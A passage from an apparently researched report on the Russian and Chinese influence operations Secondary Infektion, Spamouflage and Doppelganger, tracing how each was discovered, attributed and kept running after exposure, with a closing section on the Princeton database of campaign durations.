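| 6 December 2019 | Reddit ties the trade papers to the operation | Account patterns, outside reports, law-enforcement indicators | 5 years 11 months |
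| 16 June 2020 | Graphika publishes its full reconstruction | Shared traits across 2,500 items | 6 years 5 months |

The January 2014 start date comes from the Blue Man's first LiveJournal post, when he was writing in Russian about Russian politics. One of the earliest known forgeries, a letter about an invented Ebola outbreak in Ukraine, dates from 23 October 2014. If the operation is counted from that letter, it ran for about four and a half years before Facebook's announcement.

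### Evidence for a Russian origin

Facebook's technical evidence is probably the strongest reason to place the operators in Russia, but outsiders cannot check it. The public evidence also suggests they were Russian. The operators published their first attack on Turkey about a week after the country shot down a Russian jet in November 2015. They also ran a series of stories calling the 2018 Winter Olympics unsafe, and Russia was the only country banned from those games. Their English contained errors typical of Russian speakers, such as missing articles and questions like "Why the truth is concealed?" Nimmo and colleagues say that language errors alone would be "wholly insufficient" for attribution.

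The older posts are unlikely to be someone else's imitation of a Russian operation. In 2017 and 2018, burner accounts published forged letters about Russian interference in Sweden's election. They then published another forgery, supposedly from the Ukrainian prime minister's office, which made it look as if Ukraine had invented the interference. If Ukraine had been responsible, its officials would have had to copy Secondary Infektion's exact methods almost two years before anyone described them publicly. Graphika concluded that the same Russian operators had written all of the letters to discredit Ukraine. Imitation became more plausible after June 2019, when anyone could read how the operation worked.

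It is much less clear who in Russia was responsible. Aleksejeva and colleagues suspected a professional team, possibly connected to Russian intelligence, because of the operation's scale, its secrecy and its impersonation of people in politics. But they stressed that operating from Russia does not prove a link to the Russian state. In August and September 2018 the operators spent two weeks portraying Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's prime minister, as a drunk, which makes it harder to judge who was responsible. Graphika took this as a sign of rivalry inside the Kremlin, but that is guesswork without knowing who ran the operation.

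Later investigators have not settled who ran Secondary Infektion. In August 2021 Recorded Future judged that the operation was probably state-sponsored but said that nobody had attributed it to a specific group. Recorded Future also counted Ghostwriter, a campaign known for using hacked websites, as part of the same family. The security company FireEye disagreed because Ghostwriter relied on hacking and developed personas, and Secondary Infektion did not. In 2022 Cybersecurity Dive still called Secondary Infektion a "suspected Russian campaign".

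In December 2023 the British government blamed the theft of the trade papers on hackers linked to the FSB, Russia's security service. No one seems to have come closer to naming an operator. But a different group may have posted the papers, and Recorded Future had found no public explanation of how they got from the hackers to the Reddit accounts.

Exposure reduced the operation's output but did not end it. The Blue Man published a sarcastic attack on DFRLab in July 2019 and then stopped posting, and English-language articles became much rarer. In 2021 Recorded Future found that the operators were still publishing forgeries, though less often and with few changes in method. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they spread a false report that President Zelensky had killed himself, according to research by the security company Mandiant, summarised in Dark Reading's *Pro-Russian Information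 Operations Escalate in Ukraine War*. CTV News' *Pro-Russia online operatives falsely claimed Zelenskyy committed suicide, cybersecurity firm says* reported that they planted it on only "a very limited number" of websites.

### What the burner accounts cost

Each time the operators abandoned an account, they lost any followers it had, and the next one started with no audience, reputation or personality. On Reddit, the burner account that posted about Catalonia submitted the same article five times in under an hour and received three votes in total. Articles elsewhere typically got a few dozen or a few hundred views. The Blue Man, a persona the operators kept for more than five years, did get readers to comment on its posts.

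Burner accounts made the operators harder to trace and also meant that few people saw the posts, and these two effects are difficult to separate. The recurring characters of 2014 to 2016 also had small audiences and escaped public exposure until 2019, which suggests that obscurity may have protected the operators as much as technical caution did.

A few stories reached more people when somebody with an existing audience repeated them. In 2015 the operators forged a letter in which Ukraine's speaker of parliament lobbied for President Poroshenko to win the Nobel Peace Prize. The British conspiracy theorist David Icke shared the claim, and the Russian state outlet Sputnik covered it in three languages. In December 2018 the operators published a fake guide telling migrants which crimes they could get away with in Germany. The original article received 13 engagements, such as shares and likes,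 but a version on Journalistenwatch, a German anti-immigrant site, received more than 3,500.

That German story spread without exposing the operation. Journalistenwatch credited the guide to an Arabic-language forum, by way of unspecified "social networks", so its readers had no link back to the burner accounts. DFRLab traced the story only months later, using Facebook's list. The trade papers drew a much faster investigation, but those papers had reached the leader of a major party during an election campaign, and by then researchers knew what to look for.

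The operators kept using this method for years, even though it rarely found readers and they could see the low vote counts and automatic removals. Their persistence remains puzzling, but Nimmo and colleagues suggest that they may have been working to production quotas. If so, their managers may have counted articles rather than readers, and the lack of an audience would have mattered little to the operators.

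## Spamouflage: found after about a year, tied to named officials years later

Spamouflage is a Chinese operation that floods social media with political videos, cartoons and articles, most of which almost nobody sees. Graphika exposed it on 25 September 2019, about a year after its earliest known political posts, but concluded that no government was behind it. In April 2023 US prosecutors charged 34 Chinese police officers over a very similar campaign, and that August Meta linked Spamouflage itself to Chinese law enforcement. The two accusations may well concern the same organisation, but the public evidence does not prove it.

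### Politics among the cat videos

The name "Spamouflage" combines "spam" and "camouflage". Graphika's original report, *Cross-Platform Spam Network Targeted Hong Kong Protests* (Nimmo, Eib and Tamora, 2019), described accounts that posted political videos in Chinese among many more clips of cats, landscapes and dancing. Their first regular target was Guo Wengui, a Chinese billionaire in New York who often criticises the Chinese Communist Party. In 2019 they also began attacking Hong Kong's protesters and praising its police. When Facebook removed a Page called "Lindawong", its last three posts were two recipes and a video praising the Hong Kong police.

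Many of the accounts had once belonged to other people. A YouTube channel called "Michael Welsh" had more than 796,000 views, nearly all of them for episodes of *The Good Life*, a British sitcom from the 1970s. It posted the last episode in September 2016 and nothing more until 9 June 2019, when it posted a video urging Hong Kong's people to support the extradition law that had set off the protests. On Facebook, the accounts of several young men in Bangladesh suddenly began posting in Chinese, and a friend of one man asked him in Bengali what he had said.

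The operators had evidently bought or hijacked these accounts in a hurry, without deleting the old posts, and they did not keep the old audience. The sitcom episodes had averaged around 20,000 views each, while the extradition video got 45. On Facebook, the researchers found more than 120 accounts and Pages that liked and shared one another's posts, but almost no one else reacted to them.

### When it began

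The start of the operation is hard to date because it used accounts bought second-hand. Three of the YouTube channels that attacked Guo in October 2018 were created between July and September 2017, as were many of the Twitter accounts. But the channels looked like ordinary commercial spam accounts that the operators had acquired in late 2018, so it was probably a spam seller who opened them in 2017.

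A better starting point is September 2018, when the Twitter account @KimberlyBlackbx began attacking Guo in Chinese. The account dates from 2013 but has no visible posts before that month. Earlier posts may have disappeared. Graphika also found YouTube channels from early 2017 that copied Guo's name and profile picture, but it doubted that all of them belonged to the same effort.

The network turned to Hong Kong in June 2019, although some of its accounts had switched to Chinese in March and April, and criticism of the protests had been building since April.

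Later reports give different start dates. Reuters's *Meta pins Spamouflage influence campaign on Chinese law enforcement* (Paul, 2023) says parts of the campaign had been active since 2018, while its *US voters targeted by Chinese influence online, researchers say* (Bing and Paul) puts the start at 2017 or earlier. Graphika later dated the political campaigns to the summer of 2019, although it had documented the 2018 attacks on Guo. According to CyberScoop's *Research outs poorly constructed disinfo campaign aimed at Hong Kong protests*, the campaign had run for years, gone largely silent in 2017 and restarted in June 2019. That history probably includes sitcom uploads made by someone other than the operators.

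### From Twitter's archive to the network

In August 2019 Twitter, Facebook and YouTube removed accounts that they tied to a Chinese state operation against the Hong Kong protests. Twitter also published more than 3.5 million tweets from the accounts it removed, including the tweets that Wallis and colleagues analysed. Graphika's researchers noticed that several of the accounts repeatedly linked to a YouTube channel called "Rumor Shredder", which mainly attacked Guo.

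YouTube had already removed that channel and deleted its videos in the second quarter of 2019, but a channel with the same name was posting by 9 April. YouTube did not explain the removal at the time or when CyberScoop asked in September, and nobody outside the company learned from the removal that a network existed.

The new channel's first video was identical to one that the old channel had posted by 23 October 2018. Graphika knew this because a Facebook post sharing the original had survived, with its headline. The researchers then searched for that headline and for the deleted video's web address:

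- **YouTube:** Seven other accounts had posted the same video in late October 2018. Four had uploaded only two seconds of it, probably because of badly written software, and two of those four posted the same videos in the same order. Searches for other Rumor Shredder headlines turned up more channels, including "Michael Welsh".
- **Twitter:** Links to the videos led to several clusters of accounts. Three accounts from March 2019 wrote about food, animals and travel, had "I love you" in their bios, and occasionally attacked Guo or the protesters.
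- **Facebook:** Two Pages had shared the old video. One had a single follower, but it often reposted material from other accounts, and those led the researchers to most of the Facebook network.

The search took only a few weeks. It worked because the operators had posted the same material on every platform, so searching for a headline from one platform turned up matching accounts on the others. They never fixed this. Meta's quarterly *Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues, 2023) noted that a Spamouflage account typically posted the same article five to ten times over a few days, whereas Secondary Infektion usually abandoned an account after one post. Spamouflage's headlines were also easy to recognise, such as one that began "Rummors and truth of COVID-19".

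The operators might have stayed hidden longer if they had attacked only Guo. Their attacks on him had continued for months without anyone publicly describing a network, and Graphika found its first leads in data that Twitter released because of Hong Kong.

### The first verdict on who was responsible

Graphika's researchers judged in 2019 that they had found "a smaller and less professional network" run by unknown individuals, not a state-backed operation like the one Twitter and Facebook had just exposed. They based this on the low quality of the work. The accounts had been gathered hastily, and the network had no plan for reaching real people.

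Some evidence had already suggested state involvement. Five of the accounts that Twitter had linked to the Chinese state shared the Rumor Shredder headline or link seven times between 23 and 26 October 2018, but that could have meant only that two customers had used the same spam seller. By September 2024, Graphika had reversed its view. Its report *The #Americans* (2024) attributed Spamouflage to Chinese state-linked actors with high confidence, citing open-source indicators and assessments from industry partners.

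In hindsight, Spamouflage's poor quality was weak evidence against state involvement. Officials who pay for volume will get it, even if the content is poor, and Meta's investigators suspected that the operators were trying to fill a quota.

### Two accusations in 2023

On 17 April 2023 the US Justice Department announced charges against 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, the national police (Taipei Times, 2023). Prosecutors named all 34. The legal site Lawfare listed two counts, conspiracy to transmit interstate threats and conspiracy to commit interstate harassment.

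According to *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, the 34 officers belonged to a Beijing task force called the "912 Special Project Working Group". Prosecutors alleged that the group ran thousands of fake personas on Twitter and other sites, some posing as Americans, and rewarded officers who operated several without detection. Investigators had obtained a guide for new members on creating and maintaining fake accounts, official instructions to produce articles and videos on set themes, and evidence of a standing order to harass one well-known critic. Officers carried out that order partly through death threats. These remain allegations because no court has tried the defendants, who are believed to be in China.

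The prosecutors' announcement does not mention Spamouflage. Many of the subjects it describes match Spamouflage's, including Hong Kong, Covid-19 and the unrest after George Floyd's murder, but any Chinese propaganda office might have covered those.

Meta made the explicit connection on 29 August 2023. Its investigators had started from press reports about online attacks on a human-rights organisation in late 2022. They removed 7,704 Facebook accounts and 954 Pages, and tied these to the clusters Meta had been deleting since August 2019. They called Spamouflage the largest known cross-platform covert influence operation.

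Much of what Meta published shows that the operation was centrally directed. Groups of accounts in different parts of China posted on an office schedule, with bursts in the morning, early afternoon and evening, and breaks for lunch and supper. Groups hundreds of miles apart used the same proxy servers. Hundreds of accounts posted identical "personal" comments, occasionally with what looked like a serial number attached, as if somebody had pasted them from a numbered list.

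None of this identifies the police. Meta said only that it had found links to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement". It did not name a ministry, unit or person, or publish its evidence for the link. Renée DiResta, who used to analyse platform takedowns at Stanford, wrote in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (2026) that IP addresses and login patterns might convince a platform that a network operated from China without establishing who ran it. Meta may have had better evidence, but outsiders cannot check it.

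Prosecutors named the officers but did not mention Spamouflage, which Meta identified without mentioning any officers. The simplest way to reconcile the two accounts is that the 912 group ran Spamouflage. This does not fit perfectly, because the charged officers worked from one facility in Beijing while Meta found operators across the country. The Beijing group could have been one of many police teams.

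### An apparent insider's reports

Later evidence supports the idea of many teams. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a banned ChatGPT user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, who had asked the chatbot to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Communist Party. According to one of these reports, 300 people in the user's province worked on the operations. Other reports mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere.

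The user also described a website that published personal details of more than 20 dissidents, and called it a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". OpenAI's investigators found that phrase in the logo of revealscum.com, a site they had publicly linked to Spamouflage in May 2024. This is probably the best public evidence that Chinese police run at least part of Spamouflage, because it connects an apparent insider's description to a particular Spamouflage site. It does not identify the 912 group, and the user could have been exaggerating for a superior. OpenAI said it could neither prove nor disprove all of the claims.

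| Date | Public step | Evidence behind it | Time since September 2018 | Time since June 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2019 | Graphika identifies the network | Twitter's data, matching headlines and links | About 1 year | About 3½ months |
| 17 April 2023 | US charges 34 police officers, without naming Spamouflage | Internal guide and instructions | 4 years 7 months | 3 years 10 months |
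| 29 August 2023 | Meta links Spamouflage to Chinese law enforcement | Undisclosed | 4 years 11 months | 4 years 2 months |
| February 2026 | OpenAI connects a police-linked user to a Spamouflage site | The user's status reports, matching logo | 7 years 5 months | 6 years 8 months |

Graphika's report was the first public report on the network and also identified it. Counting from the oldest 2017 accounts instead of September 2018 would lengthen the delay to about two years and two months. Counting from September 2018 to Twitter's August 2019 announcement would shorten it to 11 months. That announcement could count as the first report because some of the accounts it covered had promoted Rumor Shredder.

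If we accept that the 912 group ran Spamouflage, the US charges in April 2023 both named the operator and gave official confirmation, just over three and a half years after Graphika found the network. On a stricter view, the charges do not count as official confirmation, and Meta came closest to naming an operator that August.

### What exposure changed

Facebook removed the accounts that Graphika had identified, and Twitter removed at least some. The operators were back within months. *Return of the (Spamouflage) Dragon* (Nimmo, François and colleagues, 2020) found them early in 2020 using a mixture of new, revived and hijacked accounts to post about Hong Kong and defend China's response to Covid-19.

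That June they began making English-language videos attacking the Trump administration, with automated voice-overs full of language mistakes. *Spamouflage Goes to America* (Nimmo, François and colleagues, 2020) reports that they could produce a video within 36 hours of an American official's statement. For the first time, some of the network's accounts used AI-generated profile pictures. The videos do not seem to have attracted any genuine users.

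Repeated removals affected where the operators worked. By 2023 Meta's investigators had traced them to more than 50 platforms and forums, including a Nigerian discussion board and a local Australian one, and had found a little content in Latin and Welsh. The operators often posted an article on a small site first and then shared the link on Facebook. Meta thinks they did this because its automated systems kept catching their accounts. They had also started using a British student forum and two blogging sites that Secondary Infektion had used but other operations rarely or never had. Meta's investigators suggested that operators may pick up ideas from published reports about one another, in which case exposing one operation could help others.

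A bigger change came in mid-2023, when more of the accounts began to pose as American voters. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, reported four such accounts in April 2024, and Graphika described 15 more on X and one on TikTok that September. Investigators already knew the operation well, but its new approach had gone unreported for most of a year.

The impersonations were more elaborate than the old spam but not much more careful. One supposed anti-war activist explained a three-week silence as a "depression relapse". A supposed American journalism student posted in Chinese about a utility bill and then deleted the post. The most successful persona, "Harlan", posed at various times as a military veteran in New York, a 29-year-old Trump supporter and a 31-year-old influencer in Florida. One of its TikTok videos, which mocked Joe Biden, got 1.5 million views, far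 more than the operation's posts usually received.

Public identification did not always lead to prompt removal, either. In November 2023 Meta listed 90 accounts on X that belonged to foreign networks. Most were Chinese accounts posing as North Americans, a disguise much like Spamouflage's, though Meta did not call them Spamouflage. According to Stanford FSI's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* (2024), X had removed only four of the 90 by 16 February 2024, when The Washington Post reported that the accounts were still up. X suspended 81 more about 12 days later.

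### Still active in 2026

In January 2025 the operators posed as Safeguard Defenders, a human-rights group in Spain, and urged people to overthrow the Spanish government. Graphika said it had never before seen Spamouflage directly call for a foreign government's overthrow. The operators were still trying new methods in July 2026, when *Save the Date for Spamouflage* (Fulde-Hardy, 2026) described how they altered flyers to disrupt events critical of China. *Ore Else* (Turner, 2026), published the same month, reported that they had targeted coverage of copper smuggling in Chile.

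The operators also returned to American elections. On 30 October 2026, four days before the midterms, Graphika's *The #Americans* (2026) identified three groups of Spamouflage-linked accounts on X. One included a Philippine culture account with more than 200,000 followers, which the operators had somehow acquired. All three groups used punctuation typical of someone typing English on a Chinese keyboard. Another account, @speedysmm4547, named its banned predecessor in its bio and told users to follow the new account. It had been posting about American politics since June 2025, 16 months before Graphika's report.

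It is now difficult to tell which networks belong to Spamouflage. In February 2026 the Washington think tank FDD (2026) described a probably Chinese network whose tactics "closely mirror" Spamouflage's, and in August X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, but did not use the name Spamouflage. These may be the same operators or different ones with similar methods.

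Few Americans seem to have paid attention to any of this. Darren Linvill, who tracks the operation at Clemson University, called it "famously bad at mimicking real Americans" in an interview with Tang (2026, *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*). The Chinese embassy told Tang that China has never interfered in US elections.

Linvill thinks the operation has been more effective at silencing people, because its accounts frequently harass members of the Chinese diaspora. The status reports that OpenAI saw described the same aim. In one, the user claimed that operators had provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X, filed thousands of complaints about the replies, and created dozens of fake accounts in Hui's name. In late November 2025, X was restricting Hui's real account, and searches for the name brought up the fakes. OpenAI could not confirm that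 the complaints had caused the restriction.

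## Doppelganger: exposed within about four months, and still running afterwards

Doppelganger is a Russian operation that publishes invented articles on copies of real news websites. It began in May 2022, about three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The German news site T-Online exposed it on 30 August, and within a month researchers and Meta had publicly identified more than 60 of its websites. Governments have since sanctioned its operators and seized many of its web addresses, and hackers have leaked its internal files. In October 2026 it was still targeting elections in three countries.

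### How a cloned newspaper worked

The operators first bought web addresses that looked like those of real news outlets. They registered spiegel.ltd and spiegel.fun to imitate Der Spiegel's spiegel.de, and used misspellings such as t-onlinl.life for T-Online. *Doppelganger*, a 2022 report by Alaphilippe, Machado and colleagues for the research group EU DisinfoLab, counted 1,589 possible endings for a web address, far more than any publisher could reasonably register.

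Meta's *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2022) describes a fake Guardian article from early July that accused Ukraine of staging the murder of civilians in Bucha. The operators copied the newspaper's design, including its cookie notice and working links to real articles. The fake article carried a real Guardian journalist's photograph and the exact publication time of one of that journalist's genuine articles. The same story appeared that day in Italian on a copy of the news agency ANSA's site and in German on a copy of Der Spiegel's.

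The operators set the clones' front pages to forward visitors to the real newspapers' websites, and only the full address of a fake article opened the fake. A reader who deleted the end of a fake Spiegel article's address to check its source would therefore have reached the real Spiegel site.

The links in advertisements also filtered visitors by location. Visitors in Germany saw the fake article, while those elsewhere got "Old Sultan", a fairy tale by the Brothers Grimm. This made the articles harder for foreign investigators and moderators to find. Qurium, a Swedish foundation that investigates attacks on independent media, realised it needed a German internet connection only after finding a server whose file list the operators had left open.

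To bring in readers, the operators bought ads through Facebook Pages with names like "Physically zjc3", most of which they used briefly and abandoned. They also used fake accounts to post links in the comments on popular Pages, and an unusually large number of these accounts claimed to work at Netflix. One account replied to a good-morning post on the German Page of the wrestling company WWE with a comment about weapons for Ukraine. Meta removed 1,633 Facebook accounts and 703 Pages, and found that the operators had spent about $105,000 on ads.

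### From the first Page to the first report

The earliest dated trace in Meta's report is a Facebook Page called "Freies Deutschland" ("Free Germany"), created on 15 May 2022. On 27 May the operators used the same name to launch a petition against Germany's "unacceptable generosity" towards Ukrainian refugees. It got ten signatures, according to Echtermann and Jonas's investigation for the German outlet Correctiv, *Forged government documents and fake news sites*. The operators registered their first clone addresses on 5 and 6 June, and from mid-July they aimed almost all new ones at Germany.

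The operation may have started earlier. EU DisinfoLab's *Doppelganger Hub* (2022), an archive the group has kept updating, dates the wider effort to at least February 2022. That effort includes War on Fakes, a pro-Russian site that imitated fact-checking and shared infrastructure with one of Doppelganger's own news brands. But The Insider (2026), a Russian investigative outlet that obtained hacked correspondence, reports that the Kremlin did not decide to launch the operation in five European countries until the summer of 2022. If so, the activity in May might have been a trial.

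On 11 July, five weeks after the first clones were registered, the news agency RBC Ukraine warned its readers about a fake version of its site. The fake was running a poll on whether they would rather live in Poland, Ukraine or Russia. The warning concerned only that one fake. On 22 July a fake Bild video used the poll to claim that 68% of Ukrainian respondents wanted to live in Russia. The operators probably invented such figures. Qurium found that in similar polls on a fake Bild site, they had written the results into the page's code before anyone voted, and the percentages added up to only 95.

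Individual clones were easy to mistake for ordinary fraud. Readers had been sending links to them to Mimikama, a fact-checking site, since mid-August, but Mimikama was used to imitation news pages that advertised Bitcoin scams. Der Spiegel's publisher said in DW's *Fake news sites steal media brand names* (2022) that it rarely reported on copies of its website, because their creators usually wanted money and it did not want to send readers to the copies.

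T-Online discovered a copy of its own site on 26 August and wrote to the hosting company in the Netherlands. The copy was offline by 29 August but soon reappeared on a server in Colombia. The reporter Lars Wienand found more than 30 such fakes and published the story on 30 August. The broadcaster ZDF and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, which the operators had also cloned, reported on the campaign at about the same time.

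Those articles set off the larger investigations. EU DisinfoLab began work on the day T-Online published and brought in Qurium for the technical analysis. Meta also started from the German reporting, with help from DFRLab. All three organisations published their findings on 27 September.

T-Online published its article 107 days after the operators created the "Freies Deutschland" Page and 86 days after they registered the first clone. The article arguably counts as both the first public report and the identification of the network, since Wienand had already linked more than 30 sites. The September reports provide a safer date for the identification because they listed the addresses and explained what connected them.

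### What the technical evidence could prove

Qurium's *Under the hood of a Doppelgänger* began with five web addresses for cloned sites. The operators had put these sites behind Cloudflare, a service that passes traffic between a website and its visitors and so hides the server's location. But each site had a security certificate, a file that names the site and lets a browser connect to it safely, and the hidden servers sent those certificates to anyone who contacted them directly. Qurium found the servers by searching for certificates that named the clones. The servers led to more clones, eventually bringing the total to more than 50 addresses.

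The sites shared more than a server, which would prove little on its own because a hosting company may have many unrelated customers. They forwarded visitors in the same distinctive way, and all 15 videos that Qurium downloaded from different clones had file names in the same pattern, a date followed by a string of capital letters. Qurium concluded that a single actor ran the sites. It was more cautious about one fake RBC Ukraine address, which several fake articles linked to but which had none of the shared technical features.

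The open file list came from a clone of the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung and included a file from Keitaro. Advertisers use this program, made by an Estonian company, to count clicks and send different visitors to different pages. Qurium decoded the tracking data and found that the operators had set up each fake article as a separate advertising campaign. This explained how the filtering worked and suggested that the operators had to report results to a supervisor or client. It could not identify the client, since Keitaro is a commercial product. Keitaro said its licences prohibit this kind of use.

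Alaphilippe and colleagues found the text, dates and target countries of some of the ads in Meta's public ad library, and counted at least 12 campaigns. But Meta had classified only a small part of the advertising as political, and the library did not keep the rest. It also did not show who had paid for the ads or where the Pages' managers were. Meta could see the payments, but they were mostly in US dollars and euros, which did not point to Russia.

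Other details pointed to Russia. The operators had registered a fake Bild web address through Nic.ru, a Russian company, although they had bought many other addresses from American companies. The video files had Russian names, and the clock on one editing computer was set to the time zone of Irkutsk in Siberia, though China and Western Australia use the same time and anyone can change a computer's clock. A more telling clue was a fake Süddeutsche Zeitung article that reused a report from a local Russian television channel. The article described a Munich family delighted with life in Siberia and ended by telling German readers to open their fridges and see how much less food they had.

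Alaphilippe and colleagues thought this evidence pointed to operators in Russia, but they did not name any and said they could not "entirely exclude" that someone was trying to frame Russia. Their caution was reasonable. There was strong evidence that one group ran the clones, but a careful impostor could have planted most of the evidence about its location.

### Naming the Social Design Agency and Structura

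In September 2022 Meta said only that the network came from Russia. That December it named two Russian companies, Structura and the Social Design Agency, as the operators. VIGINUM, the French government service that monitors foreign digital interference, confirmed this in June 2023. The following month the European Union froze the assets of both companies and sanctioned some of the people who ran them. The US Treasury imposed its own sanctions in March 2024.

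On 4 September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 of the operation's domains and published extensive evidence about how the companies worked. Martin (2026) reports in *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor* that prosecutors also identified Sergei Kiriyenko, first deputy chief of staff in Russia's presidential administration. The EU has since alleged that the agency's major foreign operations need Kiriyenko's approval.

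| Date | Public step | Evidence behind it | Time since 15 May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 August 2022 | T-Online reports more than 30 clones | Its own cloned site and a search for others | 3½ months |
| 27 September 2022 | EU DisinfoLab, Qurium and Meta describe the network | Domain, server and video data; Meta's own records | Nearly 4½ months |
| December 2022 | Meta names the two companies | Meta's investigation | About 7 months |
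| June 2023 | France confirms the attribution | VIGINUM's investigation | About 1 year 1 month |
| July 2023 | The EU sanctions both companies | Government attribution | About 1 year 2 months |
| 4 September 2024 | The US seizes 32 domains | Court filings | 2 years 4 months |

All four milestones fell within about 13 months. For Secondary Infektion, nobody had published even the first after five years.

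### What the operators made of being exposed

A few weeks after the US seizure, Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that it had received hacked files from the Social Design Agency. Thomas Rid, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, examined them for his *Foreign Affairs* article "The Lies Russia Tells Itself" and then discussed them on a podcast (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024). EU DisinfoLab recommends the article for its account of how Russian propagandists use excessive coverage of their supposed successes.

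More evidence of this came out in October 2026. Lyndell (2026), in *Putin's “Doppelgängers”*, used hacked correspondence between the agency and the presidential administration to describe a folder the agency had put together for the Kremlin. The agency called it "Collection of publications on the work of the Doppelgänger group", adopting the name that investigators had given the operation. It held reposts of a false story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, alongside articles debunking the story.

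It makes sense for a contractor to keep such a folder. The agency needed to convince the officials who paid it that people abroad were noticing its work, and a debunking article in a foreign newspaper showed that somebody had. A government's angry statement might have been even stronger evidence. The operators therefore had some reason to welcome press coverage.

Still, the operators spent money and effort hiding their servers, filtering visitors by country and replacing blocked addresses, which suggests they did not want investigators to find everything. They most likely disliked losing websites and accounts but did not much mind the publicity. In 2022, Alaphilippe and colleagues suspected that the operators wanted Westerners to know Russia was behind the fakes and to fear it. The need to impress a client is a simpler explanation, though both could be true.

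The folder is also poor evidence of what the agency achieved. In December 2023 JD Vance, then a US senator, complained on a podcast about cutting Americans' benefits so that one of Zelensky's ministers could "buy a bigger yacht". Lyndell credits the yacht story to Doppelganger. But the English version appeared on a site founded by John Mark Dougan, a former US marine living in Russia. Researchers usually link his sites to a separate Russian operation called Storm-1516, so the agency may have been taking credit for someone else's work. EU DisinfoLab warns that there is no verifiable evidence that all these Russian efforts are centrally coordinated.

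### What continued after each disclosure

The operators slowed down in late August 2022, then sped up when Meta began blocking their addresses. According to Qurium's list, they registered 14 new addresses between 12 and 17 September, about two weeks after T-Online's article.

A Telegram channel advertised in their petition also found a new audience in those weeks. On 6 September it claimed that two Stinger missiles meant for Ukraine had turned up on a ship in Bremen, destined for the black market. Echtermann and Jonas showed that the accompanying video had false audio. A German website repeated the channel's stories about arms smuggling. On 27 September, the day Meta and EU DisinfoLab published their findings, a Hamburg politician from the far-right AfD shared that website's report. The politician then put a formal question about it to the city's government.

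After Meta named the companies, the operators also cloned the websites of the French foreign ministry, the German interior ministry and NATO, and announced invented measures such as a tax to support Ukraine. Explainer's *The Return of the “Doppelganger”* reports that from 2023 they also launched dozens of original news sites in German, French, Italian, Hebrew and other languages, which mixed political articles with sport and women's issues. Because these sites didn't impersonate newspapers, no newspaper had an obvious reason to complain. In November 2023 more than a thousand linked accounts on X spread pictures of Stars of David painted on buildings in Paris.

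The first sanctions did not noticeably shrink the operation either. In June 2024 the German Federal Foreign Office described a "new dimension" of scale and automation, with tens of thousands of fake articles and amplifying accounts and several million tweets. Meta removed more than 5,000 accounts and Pages between May and August that year, and OpenAI banned accounts the operators had used to produce content.

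The American seizure and the leak in September 2024 seem to have hurt the operation more. Explainer reports that many of the sites went offline, though the operation later returned. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) examined how the agency had used Meta's advertising system since 2022. *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (2025), from the Psychological Defence Research Institute at Lund University, used the leaked documents to assess the agency's capabilities. In July 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned AEZA Group, a Russian hosting company that had served the campaign.

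By then the operators had registered the three domains they would use in October 2026. In 2024 they had imitated the Israeli site Walla! at walla.re and the French magazine Le Point at lepoint.foo, which they replaced with walla.ist and lepoint.fyi. Alethea found that they had registered the fake Le Point and a fake Le Parisien seven seconds apart.

The agency did more in 2026 than clone newspapers. According to The Insider, it sent the Kremlin reports about a website that attacked Armenia's leaders before the country's June election. In Israel it created expert organisations that posed as independent, and according to its documents, participants in the campaign had links to journalists, rabbis and members of parliament. On 16 November 2026 the EU sanctioned 24 of the agency's employees, including caricaturists and a system administrator. Britain had already sanctioned 22 of them. The EU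 also put the agency on its sanctions list again, under rules that could let the EU ban dealings in servers and network equipment.

### Whether exposure reduced its reach

Early exposure did not end Doppelganger. It is harder to say whether it reduced the audience, because the audience was already small. About 4,000 accounts followed the Pages that Meta removed in September 2022, and the operators' own accounts posted the overwhelming majority of links to the cloned sites. Meta's automated systems had caught most of the accounts, Pages and advertisements before its investigators started work. Alaphilippe and colleagues called the operation sophisticated but a failure.

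The best later figures come from Bavaria's domestic intelligence service, which obtained data from two of the operation's servers covering May 2023 to July 2024. According to EU DisinfoLab's summary, the servers handled 7,983 campaigns and 828,842 clicks, or about 104 clicks per campaign and roughly 55,000 a month. Germany and France each accounted for about 30% of the clicks and the United States for 22%. By May 2023, the network had been public knowledge for at least eight months and Meta had already named its operators.

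Those numbers cannot show whether exposure helped, because no comparable count exists for the summer of 2022. They also cover only two servers, and some of the clicks may have come from automated programs or researchers. They do suggest that the operators could still reach some people after exposure, though probably not very many per article.

There is better evidence that exposure made the operators' work harder. Once investigators had identified the clones, platforms could block links to them, so the operators had to hide each link behind throwaway addresses that forwarded readers to the fake article. By August 2024 Meta had published more than 6,000 technical indicators of the operation, 96% of them forwarding addresses that it had blocked. In October 2026 a reader who clicked on one of the network's links still passed through a throwaway address, a filtering page and a forwarding server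 before reaching the fake article.

The posts carrying those links drew little genuine engagement, according to Alethea. But Google had indexed the fake articles, so people could find them without seeing the posts. Alethea also warned that AI chatbots might cite the articles in answers about the elections.

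## How long other operations ran, and what the record misses

The Internet Research Agency, Secondary Infektion, Spamouflage and Doppelganger are famous cases and may not be typical. The closest thing to a wider sample is the database of state campaigns that Martin and colleagues built at Princeton University. The foreign campaigns in it lasted 2.7 years on average. That average measures how long the campaigns ran rather than how long they stayed hidden, and the database can only include campaigns that somebody has discovered.

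### The Princeton database

To find campaigns, the researchers read 923 news stories along with reports from universities and research groups. They kept a campaign only if at least three sources covered it. Their August 2020 version contains 76 foreign campaigns, in which one state targeted another, and 20 domestic ones, in which a government or ruling party targeted its own citizens. Russia ran 64% of the foreign campaigns.

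The foreign campaigns had a median duration of two years, with a standard deviation of 1.8 years. Some lasted much longer, which raised the average. The domestic campaigns lasted 4.5 years on average, with a median of four.

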